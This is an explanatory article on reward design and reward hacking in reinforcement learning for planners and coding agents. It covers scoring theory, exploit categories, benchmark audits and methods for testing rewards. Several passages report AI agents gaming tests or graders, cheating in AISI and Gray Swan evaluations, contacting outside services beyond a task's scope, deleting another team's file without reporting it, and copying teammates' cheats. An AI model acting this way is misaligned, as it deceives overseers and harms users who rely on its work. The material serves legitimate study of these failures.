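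Another repair is to stop adding up the step scores. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports research that found summing to be a main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. In that research, judging each step by the lowest score from that step onward greatly reduced the problem. Adding more good steps can't raise the lowest score. A drawback for planning is that a robot keeps the low score from a mistake even if it recovers.

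A step can be correct without being useful, like opening and closing a drawer. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, score a partial solution by how much it helps several small models solve the problem. Its *gain* is the difference between their success rates with and without it. A model trained on these comparisons then scores new partial solutions. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each new passage is the change in this score, so a passage that leaves the score unchanged gets no reward.

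Adding this reward to an outcome reward raised average accuracy in mathematics from 55.21% to 58.09%. When Zhou and colleagues trained on step scores alone, accuracy improved and then collapsed with two older kinds of scoring model, but remained stable with theirs. A developer might not need a trained scorer for a planning task with a formal model, because a planning program can often calculate how many steps remain from each state.

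### Do outcome rewards reinforce bad steps?

When a plan succeeds despite a bad step, an outcome reward reinforces that step along with the others. Many researchers use this to explain why trained agents keep repeating useless actions, and some have introduced step rewards to prevent it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* that this explanation is wrong, because the same bad step also appears in failed plans.

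Suppose a share *q* of the rollouts contains a certain bad action. Without it, a rollout fails with probability *p*, and with it, the probability rises to *p* + *r*. The average reward is then 1 − *p* − *qr*, while rollouts with the bad action average 1 − *p* − *r*. The difference is −*r*(1 − *q*). Multiplying by the share of rollouts that contain the action gives its expected advantage, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation:

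$$\mathbb{E}[A] = -\,q\,r\,(1-q)$$

This is negative unless every rollout contains the action or the action does no harm. An outcome reward should therefore discourage bad actions on average, even though it sometimes reinforces one.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't answer the whole complaint. If a detour is harmless, *r* is zero and the outcome reward does nothing to remove it. If an action rarely causes failure, the outcome reward discourages it only weakly. Liu and colleagues describe repetition as a common mistake with a small risk. The result also doesn't apply to an action that is more common in successful rollouts, for example because only good rollouts get far enough to include it. Liu and colleagues checked this for some repeated actions and found them more often in failed rollouts, yet training did not get rid of them.

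The researchers' explanation is that training on one action also changes the probability of similar ones. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, one turn looks much like the next, and the policy chooses from a small set of actions. When the researchers updated a model on a single action there, the probabilities of actions in other situations changed too. Reinforcing a good action can therefore also make a similar bad one more likely.

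Under this formula, the pressure against a bad action is strongest, at 0.25*r*, when half of the rollouts contain it, and falls to 0.09*r* when 90% do. The danger is therefore probably greatest when a bad action is already common, because it is then hard to unlearn. Liu and colleagues recommend supervised training first, so that bad actions are rare when reinforcement learning begins.

They also trained the policy to classify actions as good or bad, to make it represent the two differently. The table compares this with GiGPO, which gives step-level credit and penalizes an action if the agent later returns to the same situation. It shows average success in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

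| Method | 1.5B, ALFWorld | 1.5B, ScienceWorld | 7B, ALFWorld | 7B, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.8% | 49.0% | 89.7% | 57.7% |
| GRPO with classification | 86.5% | 54.5% | 92.0% | 63.5% |
| GiGPO | 87.0% | 53.4% | 92.4% | 62.5% |
| GiGPO with classification | 90.1% | 57.8% | 94.3% | 64.5% |

These results don't settle the dispute, because step-level credit helped about as much as classification did, and combining them worked best. The classification training also used extra information about individual steps. Some of its labels came from checking whether the agent had returned to an earlier situation, and others came from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. The improvement could be due to this information rather than to separating good and bad actions better.

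The size of *r* matters more to a developer than who is right about the cause. An outcome reward will usually discourage a step that often ruins the plan. If a step only wastes time, the developer has to penalize it in the reward, and keep the penalty small enough that a long valid plan still scores higher than giving up.

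## How training exploits the difference between the rule and the task

Every scoring rule described so far is a substitute for a judgment that a program can't make directly, such as whether a person would accept the plan. Training raises the score, but whether it also improves the plans depends on how closely the rule matches that judgment. The match has to be closer than one might expect.

### When a stand-in reward is hackable

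Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the average rewards that policies earn under two reward functions. Let *J*(π) be the average true reward of policy π, and *J̃*(π) its average under the stand-in. The two reward functions are *hackable* if the set of possible policies contains some π and π′ with

$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

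Moving from π to π′ then raises the score while making the plans worse. If no such pair exists, the stand-in is *unhackable*.

In the apple and cup example, suppose the true reward is 1 for a plan that a person would accept and 0 for any other. Matching by longest common subsequence (LCS) gives 0.6 to plan A, which is valid, and 0.8 to plan B, which never opens the box. LCS is therefore hackable, because a policy that shifts 10 percentage points of its output from plan A to plan B raises its average score by 0.02 while lowering its average true reward by 0.1.

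Training won't necessarily end with plan B. A policy that always writes the reference plan R gets full marks under both rewards, and training may well produce that policy. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path training takes, because the results of reinforcement learning are hard to predict. They stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A stand-in that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe if the robot always cleans the same rooms, because any choice of rooms with a higher score is at least as good for the owner. A stand-in that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

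The safe version of the stand-in reward stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 under both the stand-in reward and the owner's true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 under the stand-in but 1 under the true reward, so the worse robot gets the higher stand-in reward.

### Why almost every stand-in is hackable

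Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for every environment, provided the policy may choose its actions with any probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives all policies the same average reward, both rank all policies in the same order. An unhackable stand-in therefore either scores all policies equally, which makes it useless for training, or keeps the true reward's full ranking and simplifies nothing.

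The reason is that average reward is linear in *visit counts*. The visit count *F*^π(*s*, *a*) is the average number of times that policy π takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. A policy's average reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

If we use the visit counts as coordinates, each policy is a point, and each reward function is a direction in which the average reward rises fastest. Let *u* be the true reward's direction and *ũ* the stand-in's, both of length 1. If they differ, a step in the direction *v* = *ũ* − *u* changes the two averages in proportion to

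$$\tilde u\cdot v = 1-\tilde u\cdot u > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad u\cdot v = \tilde u\cdot u - 1 < 0$$

A policy that gives every action some probability can shift its visit counts slightly in any direction the environment allows, and a small enough shift always produces another possible policy. Some such shift will raise the stand-in reward and lower the true reward unless both rewards increase in the same direction.

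For rules that score whole plans, the coordinates are the probabilities of the plans. The stand-in reward is then unhackable only if it equals the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. If the true reward depends only on whether the plan is valid, every valid plan must get the same score, and every invalid plan must get the same lower score.

Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Partial credit for failed plans can change that ranking, which is why Planner-R1's dense reward could score a policy that never produces a passing plan higher than one that does. If a near miss has some value to the developer, the credit has to match that value exactly.

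### Fewer policies, and faulty simulators

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always a useful stand-in that is unhackable but doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. They gradually rotate the direction of the true reward until two policies it ranked differently first tie. The reward at that point has created a tie without reversing the order of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line.

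The theorem is of limited help to developers because it shows only that a safe stand-in exists, not that theirs is one, and because a language model that samples its output has a continuous range of possible policies. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible doesn't help either, since their probabilities can still vary slightly in every direction. A guarantee is easier to get for a very small set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable if the set contains only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This rules out a switch between those two that raises the repaired reward but lowers the true one, but it doesn't cover the policies that training passes through between them.

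Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit the possible policies or the optimization to prevent hacking. They concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a reversal even if training would never find it, and even if the difference in true reward is tiny.

A simulator or formal model can cause the same kind of reversal even when the reward itself is right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models of an environment *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The domain file that lets a robot put down objects it never picked up is an example. A policy that always uses this error scores higher in the model than one that writes plan R correctly 90% of the time, but it never succeeds in reality.

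The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. For finite sets, it finds no guarantee like the one for rewards, but it gives a horizon, or maximum plan length, within which the harm from a reversal stays below a chosen limit.

### Five ways to score without doing the task

The theorem shows that reversals exist, but developers also need to know where to look for them. Most known exploits of plan rewards fall into five groups, each of which can be traced to a feature of the rule.

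| Exploit | What the policy does | Feature of the rule that causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Adds or repeats actions that don't help | Points add up over actions, and extra actions cost little |
| Safe actions | Picks actions that rarely fail over those the task needs | An action earns points for working, whatever its purpose |
| Early termination | Ends the attempt before doing the work | The policy decides when to stop, and stopping pays more than it can expect from going on |
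| Inaction | Leaves out parts of the task or does nothing | Mistakes cost more than omissions |
| Interference with the checker | Changes the evidence that the checker reads | The policy's actions can reach that evidence |

In the best-known case of padding, a policy in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect rewards along the course instead of finishing the race. The robot that puts the same apple in the box nine times is also padding, as is a policy that splits one step of reasoning into ten.

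Safe actions appeared in the TIER experiments, where a policy sent most requests to tools that seldom returned an error. Early termination appeared in travel planning, when the policy handed over an empty notebook in its first call. In both cases the policy rarely succeeded at the real task, and a simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose stopping early earns *u* for certain, while going on earns 1 with probability *p* and *f* otherwise. Going on pays only if

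$$p + (1-p)f > u, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{u-f}{1-f}$$

If success earns 1, stopping earns *u* = 0.5 and a failed attempt earns *f* = 0.2, attempting the task earns more on average than stopping only when the policy succeeds more than 37.5% of the time. To encourage attempts, a developer can lower *u*, raise *f*, or start with a policy that already succeeds more often.

The same inequality applies to inaction if *u* is the score of an empty plan. SymPlan's penalty for illegal steps can give a weak policy an incentive to do nothing, and so can NAVSIM's partial credit for a parked car.

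Interference differs from the other four because a better formula doesn't prevent it. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. A policy can fool a fixed program in the same way if it can alter the files, sensors or database that the program reads. A policy that writes its own planning problem can also weaken the goal before a validator reads it. Skalse and colleagues treat such tampering as a special case of reward hacking. A reward could penalize it if the recorded state includes its effects, but it is usually simpler to keep the checker's evidence where the policy can't change it.

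### Programs that pass the tests

Coding agents have the same scoring problem as planners. Many programs can meet the same specification, so developers run tests and reward programs that pass. But tests cover only some inputs and features, so a program can pass them without meeting the specification.

Training favours a program that exploits a gap in the tests over a correct one if the exploit passes more reliably, even when both get the same reward for passing. Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight, three attempts use the exploit and all pass. The other five try to write a correct program, and three of them pass. Each pass gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73, so the exploits average +0.58 and the other attempts average −0.35. The update therefore makes the exploit more common.

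*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between passing the tests and meeting the specification. Its coding agents could see one set of tests, and the researchers scored their programs on a second, hidden set. Both strong and weak models came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The visible tests mostly checked individual features, while the hidden tests checked whether the program had the underlying structure needed for real use.

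The gap between the visible and hidden test scores can reflect brittle code as well as cheating, because an agent that honestly tries to meet the specification may still write code that does worse on the hidden tests. The distinction matters less to a developer choosing a reward, because the visible tests would reinforce both kinds of program.

Agents can also find the answer instead of working it out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term *solution contamination* for runs in which an agent uses information it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. The tests can still be accurate, since the program may well be correct, but passing them does not show skill. A planner could do the same if it had access to the stored reference plan.

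### Does the habit spread to other tasks?

A policy that learns to exploit one set of tests may have learned a trick that works only on those tests, or something more general, such as looking for whatever the checker accepts. Anthropic studied this question in 2024 in a controlled setting designed to show how gaming a specification could in principle develop into tampering with the reward itself. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that training on low-stakes reward hacks led models to use new hacks and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated ways.

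OpenAI calls one possible explanation *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model has an internal representation of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what that representation predicts the grader will reward. OpenAI compares this to a classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray rather than signs of disease. In both cases, the behaviour looks right in training because the wrong cue and the right one occur together. With a new grader, a reward-seeker would look for what that grader rewards, whereas a policy that had learned only one trick would have nothing to transfer.

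OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research developed a way to test for this. They take copies of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and train each on made-up documents that describe what the model's grader favours and what another authority, such as the user or the law, favours. They then measure which of the two the model follows, and whether that changes as reinforcement learning goes on.

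*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not reproduce the effect. This small replication on a single model family doesn't refute the original result, but it does suggest that rewarding checkable answers isn't enough on its own to produce a reward-seeker. The kind of tests used, and how easily the policy could exploit them, probably matter too.

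Cheating can also spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

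The agents then received a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. What the agents had read caused these changes, so a higher rate of cheating on a new task doesn't by itself show that a training reward caused it. To show that, researchers have to train copies of one model with different rewards, then compare them using the same instructions and history.

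### Do more capable policies cheat more?

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic study of this question. The researchers built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of a road network. The researchers trained each policy on a faulty reward and then measured its true reward. They also varied the size of the policy's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

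| Task | Faulty rewards | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling cars in traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting rules in an epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Playing the Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving insulin to a patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Larger policies usually earned more of the faulty reward, but in five of the nine cases they earned less of the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain policy size, as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour.

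In one traffic task, a car had to merge onto a highway. The aim was to keep journeys short, but the reward measured average speed. Small policies merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Large policies stopped the car on the ramp, where it didn't slow the others. This raised the average speed, but the car never merged. A developer who had tested only small policies would have missed this case of inaction.

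Pan and colleagues also tested other kinds of capability. In Riverraid, where the faulty reward penalized jerky flying too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. When the policy could control the cars' acceleration more finely, the faulty reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In most cases, the two rewards were positively correlated across a policy's rollouts even while the policy was exploiting the difference between them, so a positive correlation is only weak evidence that a policy isn't doing so.

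Some of the five failures are less convincing than others. The larger insulin policies lowered the patient's health risk, which is what they were rewarded for. They count as failures only because Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the cost to a patient who can't afford much insulin. The researchers also made the rewards faulty on purpose, so five failures in nine doesn't measure how often ordinary rewards fail.

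In recent results for language models, however, stronger or larger models sometimes hacked less. In *SpecBench*, models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had a smaller gap between visible and hidden tests, though no model closed it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of different sizes that work with images and text. Under a better reward, larger models hacked less, but the lowest hacking rate in the comparison was still 11.9%, for the 32-billion-parameter model trained with that reward and clean data. With a worse reward, even that model went in the wrong direction.

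These findings are consistent if the effect of capability depends on whether the highest-scoring behaviour is also the one the developer wants. In the merging task it wasn't, since a car that never merged scored highest, and a better optimizer was more likely to find that behaviour. With a test suite, a correct program also passes, so a stronger model can earn full marks without cheating, and the shortcut loses its advantage as the model's success rate *p* rises. Greater capability should therefore reduce cheating on tasks the model can do, but not on tasks beyond its reach or under rewards that rank a bad plan first.

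Further training on the same faulty reward won't fix the second kind of case. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small grid worlds designed to reveal such failures and reported that reinforcement learning did not correct them. This is expected because the policy gets no information about what the reward leaves out.

Capability also explains only some of the differences between finished models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for unprompted cheating in its cybersecurity tests, meaning actions that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives results for five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

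The differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, and there is no steady trend from the older to the newer ones. AISI believes cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on its capability. Its figures are lower bounds, since the model that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases. In one run, a configuration error made the task impossible to complete in the normal way. The agent kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that agents turn to shortcuts when honest work can't succeed.

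The risk doesn't necessarily fall with the rate. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and more damaging when they work.

The widest range of rates comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest reported rate, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

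Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes exploiting a scoring program but also, according to Faisal, crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. This is more like the robot breaking the lid of the box than like a policy padding its plan.

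The tracker tests finished agents, not the rewards that trained them. A rate of 0.8% could mean that the developer's training tests had few gaps, that later training suppressed cheating, or that the model was good enough at these tasks that it rarely needed a shortcut. A rate of 62.8% doesn't show which rule, if any, taught the agent to cheat. To find out whether a particular reward encourages exploits, a developer has to test the reward itself.

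## Testing a reward before and during training

A developer can find many of a reward's mistakes before training starts, because a scoring program can score any plan, whoever wrote it. The easiest test is to collect a few plans, decide which ones a person would accept, and compare those judgments with the scores.

### A test set for the apple and the cup

The test set should include valid alternatives to the reference plan, plans that fail because of one action, plans with extra actions, and an empty plan. The set below has four valid plans and five invalid ones. An LCS score of 0.8 or more counts as a pass. VAL uses the domain file with three actions, and the recorded end state includes the lid's condition.

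| Plan | Should it pass? | LCS/*n* | Same end state as R | Both objects in the box | VAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: the reference plan | Yes | 1.0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A: cup first, then apple | Yes | 0.6 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| E: R, then close the box | Yes | 1.0 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| F: R, but the apple goes in, out and in again | Yes | 1.0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: never opens the box | No | 0.8 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
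| C: takes the apple out again | No | 1.0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| D: breaks the lid | No | 0.8 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| P: R's five actions in alphabetical order, three times over | No | 1.0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Empty plan | No | 0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **False rejects** | | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **False accepts** | | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

No other pass mark would fix LCS. A mark of 1.0 still accepts C and P, and a mark low enough to accept A also accepts every invalid plan except the empty one. VAL's only mistake is rejecting E, because the domain file has no action for closing the box. The developer can easily fix this by adding one, after which VAL judges all nine plans correctly.

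GRPO uses the size of a score as well as whether the plan passes, so for a graded reward the developer should also compare every valid plan with every invalid one. LCS gives the valid plan the higher score in only 10 of the 20 pairs. The comparison should also include a line of random characters, which would have shown that Belcamino and colleagues' reward ranks gibberish above plan B.

A program can produce near misses automatically by damaging correct outputs in known ways, such as by shuffling rows or adding noise. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this with outputs from 40 scientific tasks and ran the damaged copies through the real checkers. Five checkers accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to tables in which the locations of the best values were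 missing. A language model that had tried to cheat on these tasks had found none of the five flaws.

The equivalent for a plan is to delete one action or swap two neighbouring actions. Doing this to R produces nine altered plans, five by deletion and four by swapping. With one gripper, all nine fail, yet each scores 0.8 under LCS, higher than plan A. With two grippers, two of the swapped plans are valid, so someone still has to check which altered plans are wrong.

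Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that training changes which plans the policy produces, so a reward that was accurate on the test set may not be accurate on later plans. If a reward rejects all of 100 invalid plans sampled from the current policy, it could still accept as many as 3% of such plans, and training makes the invalid plans it accepts more common. The developer should therefore keep adding plans from new rollouts to the test set.

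### Eight checks from research on driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for a reward. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, and failing any of the others is a warning. The last column applies the checks to rewards for plans.

| What to look for | Example |
|---|---|
| Shaping without a guarantee: points for a way of acting instead of a result | One point each time an object goes into the box |
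| Wrong order: a clearly worse plan scores higher | LCS gives B more than A |
| Wrong attitude to risk: an attempt pays off too early or too late compared with doing nothing | SymPlan's penalty can make it pay to leave out a difficult object |
| Loopholes: an unwanted habit raises the score | Putting the same apple in the box nine times |
| Missing considerations: something that matters doesn't affect the score | The broken lid |
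| Double counting: two parts measure the same outcome | One broken rule lowers three terms of Planner-R1's dense reward |
| Trial and error: the designer adjusted the reward until a policy learned well | TIER's weights came from preliminary trials |
| Incomplete description: readers can't reconstruct the reward | The two accounts of how SymPlan treats illegal steps |

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found reward shaping in at least 13. Some rewards paid the car for staying near the centre of the lane, and one penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a driver from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the ten publications they examined closely, eight used shaping, but none of those eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

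One way to check how a driving reward ranks outcomes and accounts for risk is to compare its totals for three drives: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well but crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. In one study, this calculation was possible for nine rewards, and seven of them gave the crash a higher total than the parked car.

The other two put the drives in the right order, so the question for them is how much risk they tolerate. The earlier calculation for stopping early applies here too, with the parked car as the safe option. If *G* is the total reward for a drive, driving pays only if the probability of success is above the threshold

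$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

Knox and colleagues converted each result into kilometres per collision and compared it with US accident figures. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Even the most cautious one would favour driving for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where this standard isn't fair.)

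The first version of the NAVSIM score passes the check on order because it gives 0 for a crash, 0.58 for staying parked and 1 for a perfect drive. But it fails the check on risk because *p* is only 0.58. A policy that crashed in 40% of the four-second scenes and drove perfectly in the rest would average 0.60, slightly more than a parked car. In the second version, *p* is 0.69. ToolRL's reward fails the simpler check on order because transferring the wrong amount of money scores higher than making no call.

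With a heavier crash penalty, a policy that still drives badly might learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or keeping the true reward fixed while training with a collision weight that rises to its proper value as the policy improves.

One can test for a loophole by taking a rollout with a suspicious habit, removing the habit with the smallest possible edit, and scoring both versions. For example, a 19-step plan that puts an apple in a box nine times scores 9. An edited version that puts it in once scores 1, although the result is the same, so the repetition exploits a loophole.

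The warning about trial and error may apply to most published rewards. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the policy learned to behave acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only one training method and one length of training, and the final run is often longer than the trials.

The checks depend on someone thinking of the right drives to compare. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. Its survey found no automatic method.

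### An agent that does nothing

A trivial agent follows a fixed script and has no skill at the task, so any reward it earns comes from the scoring rule. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested τ-bench with an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

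An agent that does nothing passed the tasks whose requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, because the right outcome is an unchanged database. A second trivial agent, which copies the whole database into its reply, passed a further 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, because the checker only tests whether the required text appears somewhere in the agent's messages.

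This rule is less dangerous as a training reward than one might expect from the 38%. GRPO compares rollouts for the same task, so an empty response is not reinforced when it fails and other rollouts succeed. On an impossible task, however, an empty response gets the same reward as looking up the ticket and explaining the rule to the customer. The policy can therefore learn to leave the database unchanged without learning to explain why.

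For plans, useful scripts include ones that submit an empty plan, list every action, take random legal actions, or end the episode as soon as possible. A developer could have tried the last of these on the travel reward, where researchers discovered the one-call shortcut only by reading rollouts. A script with one fixed wording might still have missed the shortcut, because the reward depended on how the policy phrased the call. The average reward of a trivial agent is also the *u* in the earlier inequality, so the developer can use it to calculate how often a policy must succeed before honest attempts earn more reward than the trivial agent.

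Trivial agents reveal false accepts, but to find false rejects the developer needs to run a plan that is known to work. Zhu and colleagues recommend including an automatic solver for this purpose. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, they found that changes to real websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which made one agent's success rate on that section look 28 percentage points lower than it was. Rerunning the stored solutions would have exposed the problem.

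### Asking travel experts

So far, one developer has decided which plans are good. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, instead recruited 203 travel experts to compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts judging each pair. The reward is

$$R = S_{\text{format}} + S_{\text{commonsense}} + w_3\,\bar S_{\text{quality}} + w_4\,\bar S_{\text{preference}}$$

An itinerary in the wrong format gets −3, and one that breaks a commonsense rule gets 0 in total. An itinerary that passes both checks gets 2 points plus the reward's last two terms, which measure qualities such as a sensible pace and the traveller's preferences. Qu and colleagues tried many combinations of 13 weights and kept the one whose scores agreed most often with the experts' majority view.

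The reward agreed with the majority of the three experts on 60.29% of pairs, where guessing would reach 50%. Resampling the validation pairs gave a range from 53% to 67%, so the true figure could be only slightly better than chance. Agreement was low partly because the experts disagreed among themselves. Two experts agreed 71.69% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 59% of pairs. After correcting for this disagreement with a simple statistical model, Qu and colleagues estimate that the reward reaches about 82% of the best possible agreement.

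The experts saw only pairs in which both itineraries had passed the format and commonsense checks. A developer can use their verdicts to calibrate the weights, but not to find out whether those checks reject good itineraries. That would require showing experts some of the rejected itineraries.

The full score uses a language model to judge a few qualities, such as whether a trip includes famous landmarks. Qu and colleagues left these parts out of training because they expected the policy to learn to exploit the judge. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

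Leaving out the judge can change how systems rank. Qu and colleagues ranked the planning systems in their study by the rule-based parts of the score and by the full score. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.85 for requests with simple preferences, but −0.07 for requests in the traveller's own words, because the rules can't check whether an itinerary does what the traveller asked.

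Training on the rules alone still produced itineraries that people liked. Experts compared plans from Qwen3-14B and GPT-5.4 only where both were feasible. On free-form requests, they chose GPT-5.4's plan 78.5% of the time before Qwen had any training and 51.3% after GRPO. In a live test covering about 539,000 itineraries, users accepted 16.1% of the trained model's plans and 7.35% of those from the commercial model it replaced.

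These measures are good evidence because neither the experts' choices nor the users' clicks in these tests were part of the reward. But they don't isolate the reward's contribution, because supervised fine-tuning alone reduced the 78.5% to 61.4% and the live test compared two different models. The fine-tuning results also come from a single run per method.

### The distance between two rewards

Sometimes a developer has an accurate check that is too slow or expensive for training, such as a detailed physical simulation, and wants to know how closely a faster rule matches it. Training a policy on the faster rule and watching what it does can be misleading. A policy trained with LCS may always write plan R and look perfect, even though LCS ranks B above A. That ranking would matter only later, for instance if something prevented the robot from taking the apple first.

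Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore compare the rewards directly. Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison:

$$D(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R_1),\,C(R_2)\big)}{2}}$$

*C* removes any potential-based shaping from a reward, and ρ is the correlation between the two resulting rewards over a chosen collection of steps. The distance ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale, by a constant or by such shaping. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the true reward lost by training on the wrong function, provided the collection covers the steps that the best policies take.

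For rules that score whole plans from the same starting state, a simpler version uses the correlation between the plans' total scores. In the nine-plan test set, plans that should pass are labelled 1 and the others 0. The distance from these labels is 0.60 for LCS and about 0.32 for each of the other three rules. Those three rules make different mistakes despite their similar distances, as two reject a harmless plan and the third accepts a plan with a broken lid.

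The result also depends heavily on which plans are tested. Without the empty plan, the correlation between LCS and the correct verdicts is exactly zero, and the distance rises to 0.71. Adding ten more failures that score 0 lowers the distance to 0.45, so a developer who mostly tests gibberish will conclude that LCS is fairly accurate.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness with a reward designed to be deceptive. In a maze task, it matched the true reward almost everywhere but gave more reward for reaching a remote spot than for reaching the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on steps from a policy that moved at random, less than half the distance of a good reward learned from examples. Yet policies trained on the deceptive reward scored −30.4, compared with −5.5 for those trained on the learned reward. The distance rose to 0.397 when measured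 on steps from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which did reach the remote spot.

STARC, by Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances between rewards that also accounts for how the environment responds to actions. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It gives upper and lower limits on the worst loss from training on the wrong reward, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one version had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

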